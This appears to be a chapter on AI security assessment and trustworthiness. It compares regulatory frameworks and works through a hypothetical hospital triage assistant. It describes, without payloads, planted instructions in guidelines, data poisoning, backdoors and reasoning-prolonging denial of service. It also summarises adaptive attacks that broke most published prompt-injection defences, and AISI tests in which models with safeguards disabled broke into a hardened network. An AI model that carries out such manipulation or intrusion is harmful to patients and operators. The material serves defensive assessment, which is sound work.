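A hospital that knows how the triage assistant could fail still has to decide whether to rely on it. The hospital will have figures for the assistant's accuracy, speed and fairness, and separate evidence about attacks. How it should combine the two depends on what security contributes to trustworthiness.

### Trust and trustworthiness

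Trust is people's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness consists of the properties that justify relying on the system for a stated use. People can trust a system too much or too little. Radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier often followed wrong suggestions attributed to a product that didn't exist, while some pathologists rejected good advice because it contradicted their first assessment. A survey finding that 80% of nurses trusted the triage assistant would therefore give the hospital some information about the nurses' attitudes but very little evidence of whether the assistant was trustworthy.

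In 2004, Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr published an account of dependable computing that engineers still use. They defined trust as accepted dependence, and dependability as the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. Nobody can justifiably call a system trustworthy without evidence, even though it may deserve trust before anyone has examined it.

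A judgement of trustworthiness therefore has to specify the system, the use, the threat model and the evidence. Without the threat model, the same facts can support opposite conclusions. The ordinary image classifier described earlier got most unaltered pictures right and the attacked ones wrong. It would do well at sorting holiday photographs but would be useless for screening pictures from people who gain by misleading it.

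The requirements for a trustworthy AI system depend on its use. According to *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), software that recognises people in front of an automated car needs much higher reliability than software that recommends purchases in a web shop. Automated lending typically needs more fairness than quality control in a factory.

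Mock and colleagues also explain why a good verdict on a foundation model doesn't automatically apply to the products built on it. Car engineers can describe the conditions a car is meant to drive in, such as types of road and weather, and search that range for weak points. Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to write such a description for a foundation model, because it has so many possible uses. Developers compare these models on general benchmarks instead. The hospital needs to know whether the language model is sound and whether the assistant built on it grades patients properly, and the model's developer can help only with the first question.

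### Security in five frameworks

Avizienis and his colleagues treated an attack as one cause of failure among several. In their account, a fault (a worn-out part, a programming mistake or a malicious act) can put a system into a wrong internal state, and the system fails when that state affects its service. They gave dependability five attributes (availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability) and security three (confidentiality, integrity and availability). Apart from confidentiality, security in this account is largely dependability under attack.

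NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. The framework treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, and discusses robustness under that heading, separately from security. Vassilev and colleagues take their concepts of security, resilience and robustness from this framework and gauge all three by risk.

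*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue for people who audit AI applications, published by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. It uses six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Robustness comes under reliability. An auditor who wants to know whether somebody could mislead a classifier with an altered picture should therefore look at both reliability and safety and security, since the security pages alone may not be enough.

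The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) includes a guideline for assessing risks in military AI. It relates trustworthiness to accuracy and robustness, accountability, privacy and security, integrity, reproducibility, and regulations. The guideline lists integrity separately from security, and its list of the aspects that matter for safety includes integrity but not "privacy and security".

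Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Whether a system legally counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The article's fifth paragraph covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The article is binding law, but its duties do not apply yet.

| Framework | Integrity | Availability |
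|---|---|---|
| Avizienis and colleagues | Absence of improper alterations to the system | Readiness to deliver correct service |
| NIST's framework | Part of security | Part of security; resilience adds the ability to recover from unexpected events |
| Poretschkin and colleagues | No dimension of its own | No dimension of its own |
| European Defence Agency | Reliability and consistency of data, models and processes | Not on the list of aspects |
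| Article 15 | Not named, but attempts to alter use or outputs are covered | Not named, but attempts to alter performance are covered |

The 2004 definition of integrity is close to artefact integrity. An attacker's sticker on a road sign alters nothing inside the car, so under that definition the attack would count as a loss of reliability rather than integrity. The same account defines availability unusually strictly, as readiness to deliver correct service. A server that returns gibberish within 50 milliseconds responds quickly but isn't available in this sense.

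The defence guideline has the clearest gap, because none of the three attack strategies it describes is denial of service. The three are evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, which use queries to extract information about a model or its training data. The guideline mentions low throughput, but as a possible result of choosing the wrong architecture, not of an attack. An assessor who checked only the listed attacks could approve a target-recognition system that an enemy can overload.

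Article 15 also refers to "unauthorised third parties", which may not cover insiders. The hospital employee who plants an instruction in the triage assistant's guidelines has permission to edit them. A court might still reason that nobody authorised the employee to alter the assistant's outputs, so a supplier shouldn't assume that protection against outsiders is enough.

### Three views of security's role

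One view, which can be called the balance view, holds that security is one property among several and that an owner should trade it off against the others. Security takes money and computing time that could be used elsewhere, and some defences make a system less useful. An unfair decision that denies someone a loan harms that person just as much when no attacker was involved. Mock and colleagues argue that an application's purpose, rather than its technology, should determine how its owner weighs conflicting requirements. Poretschkin and colleagues similarly distinguish a system that analyses job applications from one that inspects car bodies.

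On the precondition view, security comes first because results for the other properties may not hold once somebody attacks. Suppose tests find that a chatbot answers 4% of questions wrongly in both English and Polish. Someone then plants false information in the Polish documents it reads, and the error rate for Polish speakers rises to 30%. The fairness result was correct at the time of testing, but it no longer describes the service. More test questions wouldn't have helped, because the documents contained nothing false when the tests were run.

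This argument is weaker than it may seem. The dependence also runs the other way, because a well-protected system that gives wrong answers is useless. NIST's framework puts validity and reliability at the base for a similar reason. A strict precondition would also be impossible to meet, since every system has some weakness and an owner who waited for complete security would never deploy anything.

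Under the risk view, security should be proportionate to the threat and the possible harm. Unlike the precondition view, this gives owners a reason to stop adding defences at some point. It also explains why the same weakness can be acceptable in one system but not in another.

It is difficult to estimate how likely an attack is. An owner who relied on the scarcity of real attacks in 2024 would not have expected the later campaign against AI servers. Past frequency is a poor guide when attackers go wherever defences are weak and a new target has become worth money. For severe harms, it is safer to ask what an attacker would gain and how much effort the attack would take.

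### A crop classifier, a benefits chatbot and the triage assistant

A farmer photographs a diseased leaf, and an offline phone app identifies the disease. The farmer wants accuracy across many varieties and a model small enough for a cheap phone. Nobody gains by altering the leaf, so low accuracy under evasion attacks doesn't matter to the farmer. Making security a strict precondition for trustworthiness would rule out this helpful tool, while the balance and risk views both sensibly lead to avoiding defences that reduce ordinary accuracy.

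A tampered update to the app could still mislead 100,000 farmers in the same week. Checking a digital signature on each update would help prevent this and takes almost no effort. The verdict would change if an insurer used the same model to decide claims for crop damage, because farmers would then have a reason to submit altered pictures and the evasion results would become important.

The benefits chatbot uses government web pages to answer the public's questions about welfare payments. It can't see anyone's file or approve a claim. Suppose it receives 20,000 questions a week, of which 100 are attempts to make it misbehave. A filter blocks 90 of those and 3% of the 19,900 honest questions, or 597. Unusual phrasing sets off the filter, so it blocks 8% of honest questions from people writing in a second language and 2% of the rest. If people writing in a second language ask one sixth of the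 honest questions, they receive about 44% of the wrongful refusals.

The balance view works best in this case, because the filter damages fairness and availability for little benefit. Most people who type hostile text into the chatbot affect only their own conversation, whereas somebody who alters a source page could mislead every claimant who asks about that payment. The owner should therefore put more effort into controlling the pages and less into filtering questions. The owner also needs enough capacity for the last day of a claim period, when an outage could cost people money.

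The precondition view is much more convincing for the triage assistant. Suppose its grades match those of senior doctors in 93% of past cases. Nobody had tampered with the guidelines in those cases, so the figure doesn't measure how well the assistant grades patients when somebody has. Saving two minutes on each of 100 patients doesn't make up for leaving one with internal bleeding at the bottom of the list. The risk view leads to the same conclusion without a precise probability, because the harm is severe and several people can edit the guidelines.

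The hospital could still reach different verdicts on the triage assistant's two functions, a difference that a single verdict would hide. If nurses form their own view of each patient before they see the grade, the assistant may be trustworthy enough as a second opinion. But there would still be evidence against letting it book CT scans without anyone confirming them.

### Averages, minimums and thresholds

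Organisations often want one number for trustworthiness. Suppose an assessor scores a system from 0 to 1 on six dimensions and gives it 0.9 on five of them and 0.2 on security. The average is

(5 × 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 6 = 0.78

With a pass mark of 0.75, the system passes. Giving security more weight doesn't help much, because it would need over 57% of the total to bring the average below 0.5. The other five dimensions would then share the remaining weight and hardly affect the result. A geometric mean, the sixth root of the six scores' product, is more sensitive to low scores but still gives 0.70.

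Averaging the scores lets a high score in one dimension make up for a low score in another, but a clear explanation of a patient's grade doesn't undo the effect of a planted instruction. The scores also depend on each other. The assessor measured the 0.9 for reliability without an attacker, and the poor security score suggests that reliability might be lower under attack.

The numbers may also be arbitrary, and changing them can change which system scores better even when the assessor's opinion of the systems stays the same. Suppose an assessor rates system A high on fairness and low on security, and system B medium on both. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the two systems tie. With values of 1, 2 and 5, A has the better average, and with 1, 4 and 5, B does.

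An alternative is to use the lowest score as the overall score. The system above then scores 0.2 and fails, which seems right if it is the triage assistant. But a crop classifier with identical scores would also fail, although hardly anyone has a reason to attack it, and farmers would lose a useful low-risk tool. This method would also rank a system with six scores of 0.3 above one with five scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2.

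A more reasonable method is to set a separate threshold for each dimension according to the use. The security thresholds here are invented.

| System | Threshold for security | Result with a score of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline crop classifier | 0.1 | Passes |
| Public benefits chatbot | 0.5 | Fails |
| Triage assistant | 0.8 | Fails |

Risk determines the thresholds, and a system that misses one can't compensate with a high score elsewhere. The owner can then weigh the remaining differences among the systems that meet every threshold. The method still requires judgement, because somebody has to defend choosing 0.5 over 0.4, but it makes that choice visible so that people who would bear the harm can object to it. In the Fraunhofer catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues have assessors evaluate each risk area, then summarise each dimension, and finally consider the application as a whole.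 Reporting the results at every stage would keep a bad one from being hidden in the total.

### Conflicts between accuracy and robustness

Even an owner with unlimited money can't always maximize every property of a system. Vassilev and colleagues explain such conflicts using Pareto optimality, a concept from economics. One system dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A system is Pareto optimal if no available alternative dominates it. The owner of such a system can improve one property only by giving up some of another.

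In the RobustBench figures given earlier, the ordinary classifier scored 94.78% on clean pictures and 0.00% under attack. A robust classifier from 2018 scored 87.14% and 44.04%, and one from 2020 scored 91.10% and 65.87%. The 2020 classifier scored higher than the 2018 one on both measures, so there is no reason to choose the older model on these measures alone. The ordinary classifier is better than the 2020 one on clean pictures but worse under attack, so neither is better on both measures.

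The choice between them depends on how many inputs an attacker alters. Let q be that share. The expected accuracy of the ordinary classifier is 94.78 × (1 − q), and that of the robust one is 91.10 × (1 − q) + 65.87 × q. The two are equal when

q = 3.68 ÷ (3.68 + 65.87) ≈ 5.3%

When the share of attacks is below 5.3%, the ordinary classifier makes fewer mistakes than the robust one. If a mistake caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to about 0.6%. A shop that sorts its own product photographs should choose the ordinary classifier, while a website that checks strangers' pictures for forbidden content should probably choose the robust one. But the share of attacks won't stay fixed, because people attack more often once they find that it works. The comparison covers only small changes to the pixels.

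A conflict that looks fundamental may just reflect current methods. The 2020 classifier, helped by extra training data, beat its predecessor on both measures. In the prompt-injection study described earlier, training an agent to check its own actions did not visibly reduce its usefulness, while a filter stopped the agent from finishing most of its tasks. An owner told that better security must make a system less useful should ask which defence the claim refers to.

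Security goals can also conflict with each other. Randomised smoothing, for example, protects integrity but reduces availability somewhat, because each answer takes many runs of the model. The European Defence Agency warns that defences may reduce a model's performance and efficiency. Security can conflict with privacy too. The hospital might want to keep every prompt so that it can investigate an attack later, but those prompts contain patients' symptoms and what their families said.

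### The legal position in Europe

The AI Act largely follows the risk view. It imposes its heaviest duties on systems whose intended use could do serious harm, and Article 15 requires security solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. The crop classifier is unlikely to be high-risk, and the benefits chatbot probably isn't either if it only explains the rules. However, systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits are generally high-risk. The hospital's assistant would be covered because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients.

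The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of them. The triage assistant's use puts it under the December 2027 date, though it may be unclear which date applies to a product that also counts as a medical device. Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ* reports that, according to the European Parliament's research service, late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The Commission had originally wanted the standards by April 2025.

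Standards matter because Article 15 doesn't specify what an "appropriate" level of security is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits a reference to it for the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirement unless they have reason to think otherwise. The law firm Arthur Cox's December bulletin, *Horizon Scanner* (2026), reports that the first standard to reach this point was EN 18286, which covers quality management under Article 17 and gives no such presumption for security.

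The security standard is still a draft, listed as prEN 18282 in StandICT.eu's standards directory under the title *Artificial intelligence*. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC submitted it for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to their catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*. People in Germany could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The CEN and CENELEC catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but it also shows that the draft reached an earlier stage eight months after its due date of August 2025.

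Publication could come fairly quickly if the enquiry goes well. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for AI standards that lets them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. They would then leave any comments from the enquiry to the next version. Providers would have a standard sooner, but its first edition might contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out. The Commission would still have to review the standard afterwards.

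The draft standard, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It aims for proportionate measures. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative if it can justify this in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore comply with the standard and still sell a system that a skilled attacker can defeat.

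Availability has an uncertain place in the draft. The draft defines it as being accessible and usable on demand by an authorised entity, and includes its loss among the possible sources of cybersecurity risk. But the headings for measures and tests list poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and no attack on availability. The draft also leaves conventional security to other standards, which would presumably cover an ordinary flood of network traffic. Work amplification is harder to place, because it exploits the way a model computes and can pass through conventional defences. The supplier of the triage assistant would be wise to include it in the threat model whether or not the final standard requires this.

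## How a security assessment is done and what its results prove

A security threshold is only useful if someone can check whether a system meets it. A security assessment is a planned investigation of how an attacker could harm a system and whether its protections are good enough for its intended use. Assessors should define the intended use and the threats before they choose tests, because those who start with tests tend to measure whatever their tools can measure.

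The Fraunhofer catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues provides an overall logic for the assessment. Its first phase derives specific criteria from possible damage, and its second uses protective measures and test results to argue that the system meets those criteria. Two European documents add detail. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a published standard from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) is the draft security standard described in the previous section.

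### The use, the boundary and the entry points

The assessor first writes down what the system is for. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend a profile that covers the system's task, its inputs and outputs, the larger system around it, how much people supervise it, and where it shouldn't be used. Stating where the system shouldn't be used prevents a common misuse of the results. If the hospital has the triage assistant assessed for adults in one emergency department, the result doesn't cover a children's clinic that later uses it.

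The next step is to set the boundary of the assessment, and a supplier can make a system look safer by drawing it narrowly. Testing only the language model would leave out the guideline store and the booking software, and so miss the route from an edited guideline to a CT scanner. The Fraunhofer catalogue is also narrow, since it mainly covers risks specific to AI and leaves out code quality and hardware security. An assessor who used nothing else might never look for the missing login checks that exposed so many AI servers.

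Within the boundary, the assessor lists the assets and the points where an attacker could reach them. ETSI requires developers, operators and the people who control the data to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. It also requires developers to manage the risk from functions that a product doesn't need, such as a model's ability to read images when the product uses only text. Removing such a function often takes less work than testing it.

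### The threat model and the acceptance limits

A threat model has to be specific enough for a tester to know what to try. It should give the attacker's starting point and goal, not just say "hackers". For example, an attacker might have one stolen staff login, be able to edit the guidelines and know which product the hospital uses, but be unable to see the model's weights. Their goal might be to make patients wait longer. Some threats begin with a supplier, so ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers can't resolve. Operators can then include these in their own threat models.

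Poretschkin and colleagues have assessors rank each dimension of trustworthiness as low, medium or high according to the damage a failure could do. A low ranking ends the examination of that dimension. Reliability can never rank low, because if errors did no harm, a program that produced random answers would do just as well. This saves a great deal of work, but if a low ranking is mistaken, a dimension that matters is never tested. Assessors should therefore give a reason for every low ranking, and someone else should challenge it.

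For the remaining risks, the assessor sets objectives and then criteria for judging whether the system has met them. The catalogue contains no universal pass marks, because a limit that suits a program for completing handwritten words would be too loose for one that checks signatures on contracts. The assessor has to justify each limit for the specific system, and should do so before testing, because once an attack has succeeded in 3% of trials, it is tempting to find reasons why 3% is acceptable.

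### What different tests can show

Besides tests for particular kinds of attack, the draft standard has a heading for combined tests and red teaming. Assessors do this work with six main methods, which produce different kinds of evidence.

| Method | What the testers do | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Read the software and its settings | The software enforces a particular rule, such as a login check | How the model behaves, since nobody can read this from the weights |
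| Penetration testing | Try to break into the running system within an agreed scope | The routes they tried are closed | Routes they didn't try |
| Red teaming | Pursue an attacker's goal by any permitted means, including misleading the model or staff | The defences, working together, stopped these testers | Better or more patient attackers |
| Benchmark | Run a fixed set of attacks | This version does better or worse than another on the same set | New attacks, and attacks adapted to the defence |
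| Load testing under attack | Send ordinary and hostile requests together | The service kept working under this mixture | Costlier requests and other bottlenecks |
| Formal verification | Prove mathematically that a property holds | Every input that meets the stated conditions is safe in this respect | Everything outside the conditions |

A proof is the strongest of these results but usually covers the least. Engineers might prove that the booking software never books a scan without a radiographer's approval, but they can't prove that a large language model grades patients sensibly, partly because nobody can write "sensibly" as a formula. So it makes sense to put the most important restrictions in ordinary software, where reviewers can read them and engineers can sometimes prove that they hold.

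A successful break-in is often more informative than a failed attempt because it proves that a way in exists. Even after a hundred failed attempts, there may be a way in that nobody thought of.

### Measuring availability under attack

Neither the draft standard's headings nor ETSI's provisions on testing mention load testing, so an assessor who follows them may have to add it. The average response time is a poor summary of a load test's results. Suppose 980 of 1,000 requests take 2 seconds and the other 20 take a minute. The average is 3.2 seconds, but the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, is a minute. In an emergency department, the slow requests might be for the most urgent patients.

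Testers should also measure response times for honest users separately. If a filter rejects 900 hostile requests in 0.05 seconds each while 100 honest users wait 10 seconds each, the rejections bring the average over all requests down to about 1 second and make the service look fast.

Testers should count missed deadlines separately and record the longest run of consecutive misses. They also need to send requests on a fixed schedule, because a testing tool that waits for each answer before sending the next request slows down whenever the server does, whereas real patients keep arriving while the server is busy.

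Recovery time is how long the service takes to return to normal after the attack stops. Suppose a server can handle 10 requests a second, normally receives 6, and has a queue of 1,200 when the attack ends. It clears the queue at 4 requests a second, which takes 5 minutes. If it normally receives 9 requests a second, the same queue takes 20 minutes.

### Whether the controls work

The draft standard groups protective measures under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. To prevent someone from planting an instruction in the triage assistant's guidelines, the hospital could have a second clinician approve every edit. It could detect a bad edit by regrading a few standard cases after each change, respond by disconnecting the guideline store, and resolve it by restoring the last good copy. "Control" here means limiting the consequences, for instance by letting the assistant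 book scans only for the patient it is grading.

An assessor has to find out whether these documented measures are actually in place. Poretschkin and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: documentation, test reports and descriptions of processes. Before a system goes live, they allow a favourable result based partly on processes that nobody has yet carried out. This is reasonable for a new system, but an untried plan is weak evidence, so a later assessment should check that the processes work in practice, for example by having the night staff try to switch to paper within the planned five minutes.

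ETSI requires organisations to create, test and maintain a recovery plan. It only recommends that operators make sure they can restore a known good state, although a plan would be of limited use after a poisoning attack if they couldn't. The hospital would need an old copy of the guidelines that an attacker couldn't have altered, and would need to test restoring it.

Some risk remains after an assessment. Under the Fraunhofer procedure, a system can pass despite an unmet criterion. The assessor records the gap and weighs it when judging first the dimension it falls under and then the whole application. This allows sensible exceptions, such as for a weakness that staff can work around, but it also lets an assessor under commercial pressure excuse a serious fault. The report should therefore record who accepted each remaining risk and why.

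### No successful attacks in 300 trials

Suppose testers try 300 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has the same probability p of succeeding and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

When 300 attack attempts all fail, the testers still can't rule out a success rate of about 1%. At any higher rate, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit when none succeed.

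An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

These figures assume that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. If testers reword each of 10 attacks 30 times, they have 300 trials, but the 30 versions of one attack may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, there are effectively only 10 trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. Reports should therefore give the number of distinct attacks and situations as well as the total number of trials.

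The second calculation can also be too pessimistic when attempts are not independent. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on screen tasks described earlier, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6%, evidently because some tasks resisted repeated attempts.

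An attacker who learns raises the success rate, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. In the training experiment described earlier, attackers who kept revising their text did far better than those who used ready-made attacks. Neither the 1% bound nor the 63% figure applies to such an attacker, because both assume that p stays the same.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

The best evidence on this problem comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's restrictions). The designers of these defences had mostly tested them with fixed lists of old attacks or with automated searches that were not adapted to the defence, and had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

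Nasr and colleagues instead let attackers see how the defence responded and revise their attempts. The attacks came from three kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The defences included training on known attacks and spotlighting, the method of marking text described earlier. The contestants succeeded in every scenario they faced, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none of them.

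A near-zero score against a fixed list of attacks is therefore very weak evidence of security, even if the list is long. The findings of Nasr and colleagues don't show that the defences are worthless, because they tested each one alone, whereas a real product may combine several with limits on tools. They also gave the attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, and left the question of how much effort that would take for later work. A hospital needs to know both. A defence that takes an expert three weeks to beat could be adequate for a benefits chatbot but not for a system that an extortion gang would gain from attacking.

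An adaptive test should have a stated budget. Testers should know how the defences work, be able to revise their attacks, and report how much time, money and computing they used. A hospital learns more from "Two experienced testers with full knowledge of the filter failed in 15 working days" than from "0 of 300 attacks succeeded", although the first result doesn't guarantee that a third tester would fail.

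### An assessment of the triage assistant

All numbers in this example, including the acceptance limits, are invented. The hospital wants to use the assistant to grade adult patients and book CT scans. The assessment covers everything from the paramedic's tablet to the booking software, and the assessor finds six main entry points.

| Entry point | Who could use it | Worst plausible effect | Rank |
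|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline store | Several staff, or a thief with one login | Wrong grades and needless scans for many patients | High |
| Model service on shared processors | The supplier's other customers, or a thief with an access key | Late or missing grades on a busy night | High |
| Paramedic's notes | Anyone who speaks to the paramedic | A wrong grade for one patient, which makes others wait | Medium |
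| Records used for retraining | Staff who change grades | A biased or backdoored next version | Medium |
| Model weights and software updates | The developer, the supplier, or someone who breaks into either | Control of every answer | Medium |
| Booking software | Administrators at the hospital and the supplier | Lost or altered bookings | Medium |

In the integrity scenario, somebody with a stolen login adds text to a guideline to make the assistant grade patients too low. Two independent testers get a copy of the system, full knowledge of its defences and ten working days. They then test their most effective text on 300 patient records they haven't used before. A dangerous error is a grade at least two levels lower than the same patient received without the planted text. The limit is one such error in the 300 records, which would put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 1.6%.

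The planted text causes 27 dangerous errors, or 9%, so the assistant fails. It also causes needless CT bookings for 41 patients, where the limit was none. (The 300 records show how widely one attack works. They don't show how many other attacks exist.)

The supplier fixes the booking problem by changing the booking software to reject any request without a radiographer's confirmation. Code reviewers find no other way to reach the booking function, and repeated attempts to book without confirmation fail. The code review is stronger evidence than the failed attempts because it covers requests that the testers never sent.

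The supplier has no equally firm solution for the grades, so the hospital requires a second clinician to approve every change to the guidelines. The testers submit 20 harmful edits among ordinary ones, and the reviewers catch 18. With so few trials, the true share they miss could be as high as 28%, so this control reduces the risk but the hospital can't rely on it alone.

In the availability scenario, an attacker with a stolen access key sends requests that prolong the model's reasoning during the department's busiest hour. The assistant has to return a grade within 20 seconds. The busiest hour has 30 patients, too few to measure the 99th percentile of response time, so the testers repeat it 40 times to get 1,200 legitimate requests. After the first test, the supplier limits reasoning length and gives the hospital its own processors.

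| Measure for honest requests | Limit | No attack | Attack before the changes | Attack after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median response | 8 seconds | 4 seconds | 7 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 99th percentile | 15 seconds | 9 seconds | over 20 seconds | 13 seconds |
| No grade within 20 seconds | 12 of 1,200 | 0 | 132 | 3 |
| Longest run of missing grades | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Recovery after the attack | 5 minutes | not applicable | 26 minutes | 2 minutes |

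The median stayed within its limit even when more than one patient in ten got no grade. After the changes, the assistant stays within every limit for this attack. The testers also check that a cap on reasoning doesn't cut off the most complicated genuine cases.

The department rehearses the fallback too. As calculated earlier, one nurse working on paper can't keep up with 30 arrivals an hour. If a second nurse starts within ten minutes, the first would have fallen behind by fewer than two patients.

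The verdict allows grading under certain conditions but does not allow unsupervised booking. Nurses may use the grade as a second opinion if they record their own grade first and a second clinician approves each guideline change. A radiographer must confirm every scan, and the night rota must include a nurse who can take over grading on paper. The verdict also lists what nobody tested. The hospital has only a valid signature and the developer's documents as evidence about the training data, so it has accepted the risk of a hidden backdoor.

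### How long a result lasts

A test result applies to the version the testers examined. The supplier retrains the triage assistant every three months, and the hospital may change a tool or a guideline at any time. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and the draft standard has a heading for events in a system's life that trigger testing.

A full assessment every three months would be expensive. The hospital could instead rerun the saved attacks and the load test on each new version, which mostly takes computer time. It could bring the testers back if the supplier changes the underlying model or gives the assistant another tool. Rerunning the saved attacks would show whether an old weakness had returned but couldn't find new ones, so the verdict should also have an expiry date.

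Results also go out of date because attackers improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Its main measure is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, managed tasks of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's November 2025 estimate that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded both trends.

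A doubling time of 8 months multiplies the task length by 2.8 in a year, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. These figures describe the past, and AISI says they aren't a prediction. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of those. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what the models can do with more. The estimates don't translate directly into risk, because an attack that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as harmful.

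AISI then built a harder test, called Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at 78%, for this network and this starting point.

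Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer model took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The five hours given in headlines was its fastest run. The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and its software lacked recent patches. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling them "a floor, not a ceiling".

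The test covers attacks on ordinary networks, so it provides little evidence of how easily anyone can poison a model or mislead the triage assistant. It is still relevant to the assistant because the hospital's servers, logins and booking software are part of the attack surface. Safeguards on commercial models may delay such attacks, but people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. AISI estimates that these open-weight models lag behind commercial ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

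AISI's forecast shows how hard it is to predict how long an assessment will stay valid. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget also reports that the NCSC, which helped review the network's design, advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautions that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Both statements are reasonable, since Astra's result is a good reason to repeat an old assessment but a poor basis for guessing what the new one will find.

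For the triage assistant, six months seems a defensible limit, with an earlier review if a comparable hospital is attacked or a new model makes such an attack much easier. A shorter limit would suit the network tests better than the code review of the booking software, whose conclusion holds until someone changes the code.

### Assurance cases

An assessment produces many separate results, and somebody has to explain why they justify a decision. An assurance case does this with a structured argument that starts with a claim about a particular system and use, divides it into supporting claims, and gives the evidence for each. The second phase of the Fraunhofer procedure, which Poretschkin and colleagues call a safeguarding argumentation, is similar.

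The main claim for the triage assistant might be: "Until 30 June 2027, nurses in this department can safely use its grades as a second opinion, even if an attacker has one staff login."

| Supporting claim | Evidence (invented) | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful guideline edits rarely reach the assistant | Reviewers caught 18 of 20 | Reviewers approve edits unread on busy days |
| Nurses notice dangerously low grades | A rule that they record their own grade first | Nurses copy the assistant's grade |
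| The assistant can't book a scan by itself | Code review and failed attempts | An update adds another route to the booking function |
| The department can work without the assistant | A rehearsal with 30 patients an hour | No second nurse is available |
| The model contains no backdoor | A valid signature and the developer's documents | The developer trained on poisoned data |

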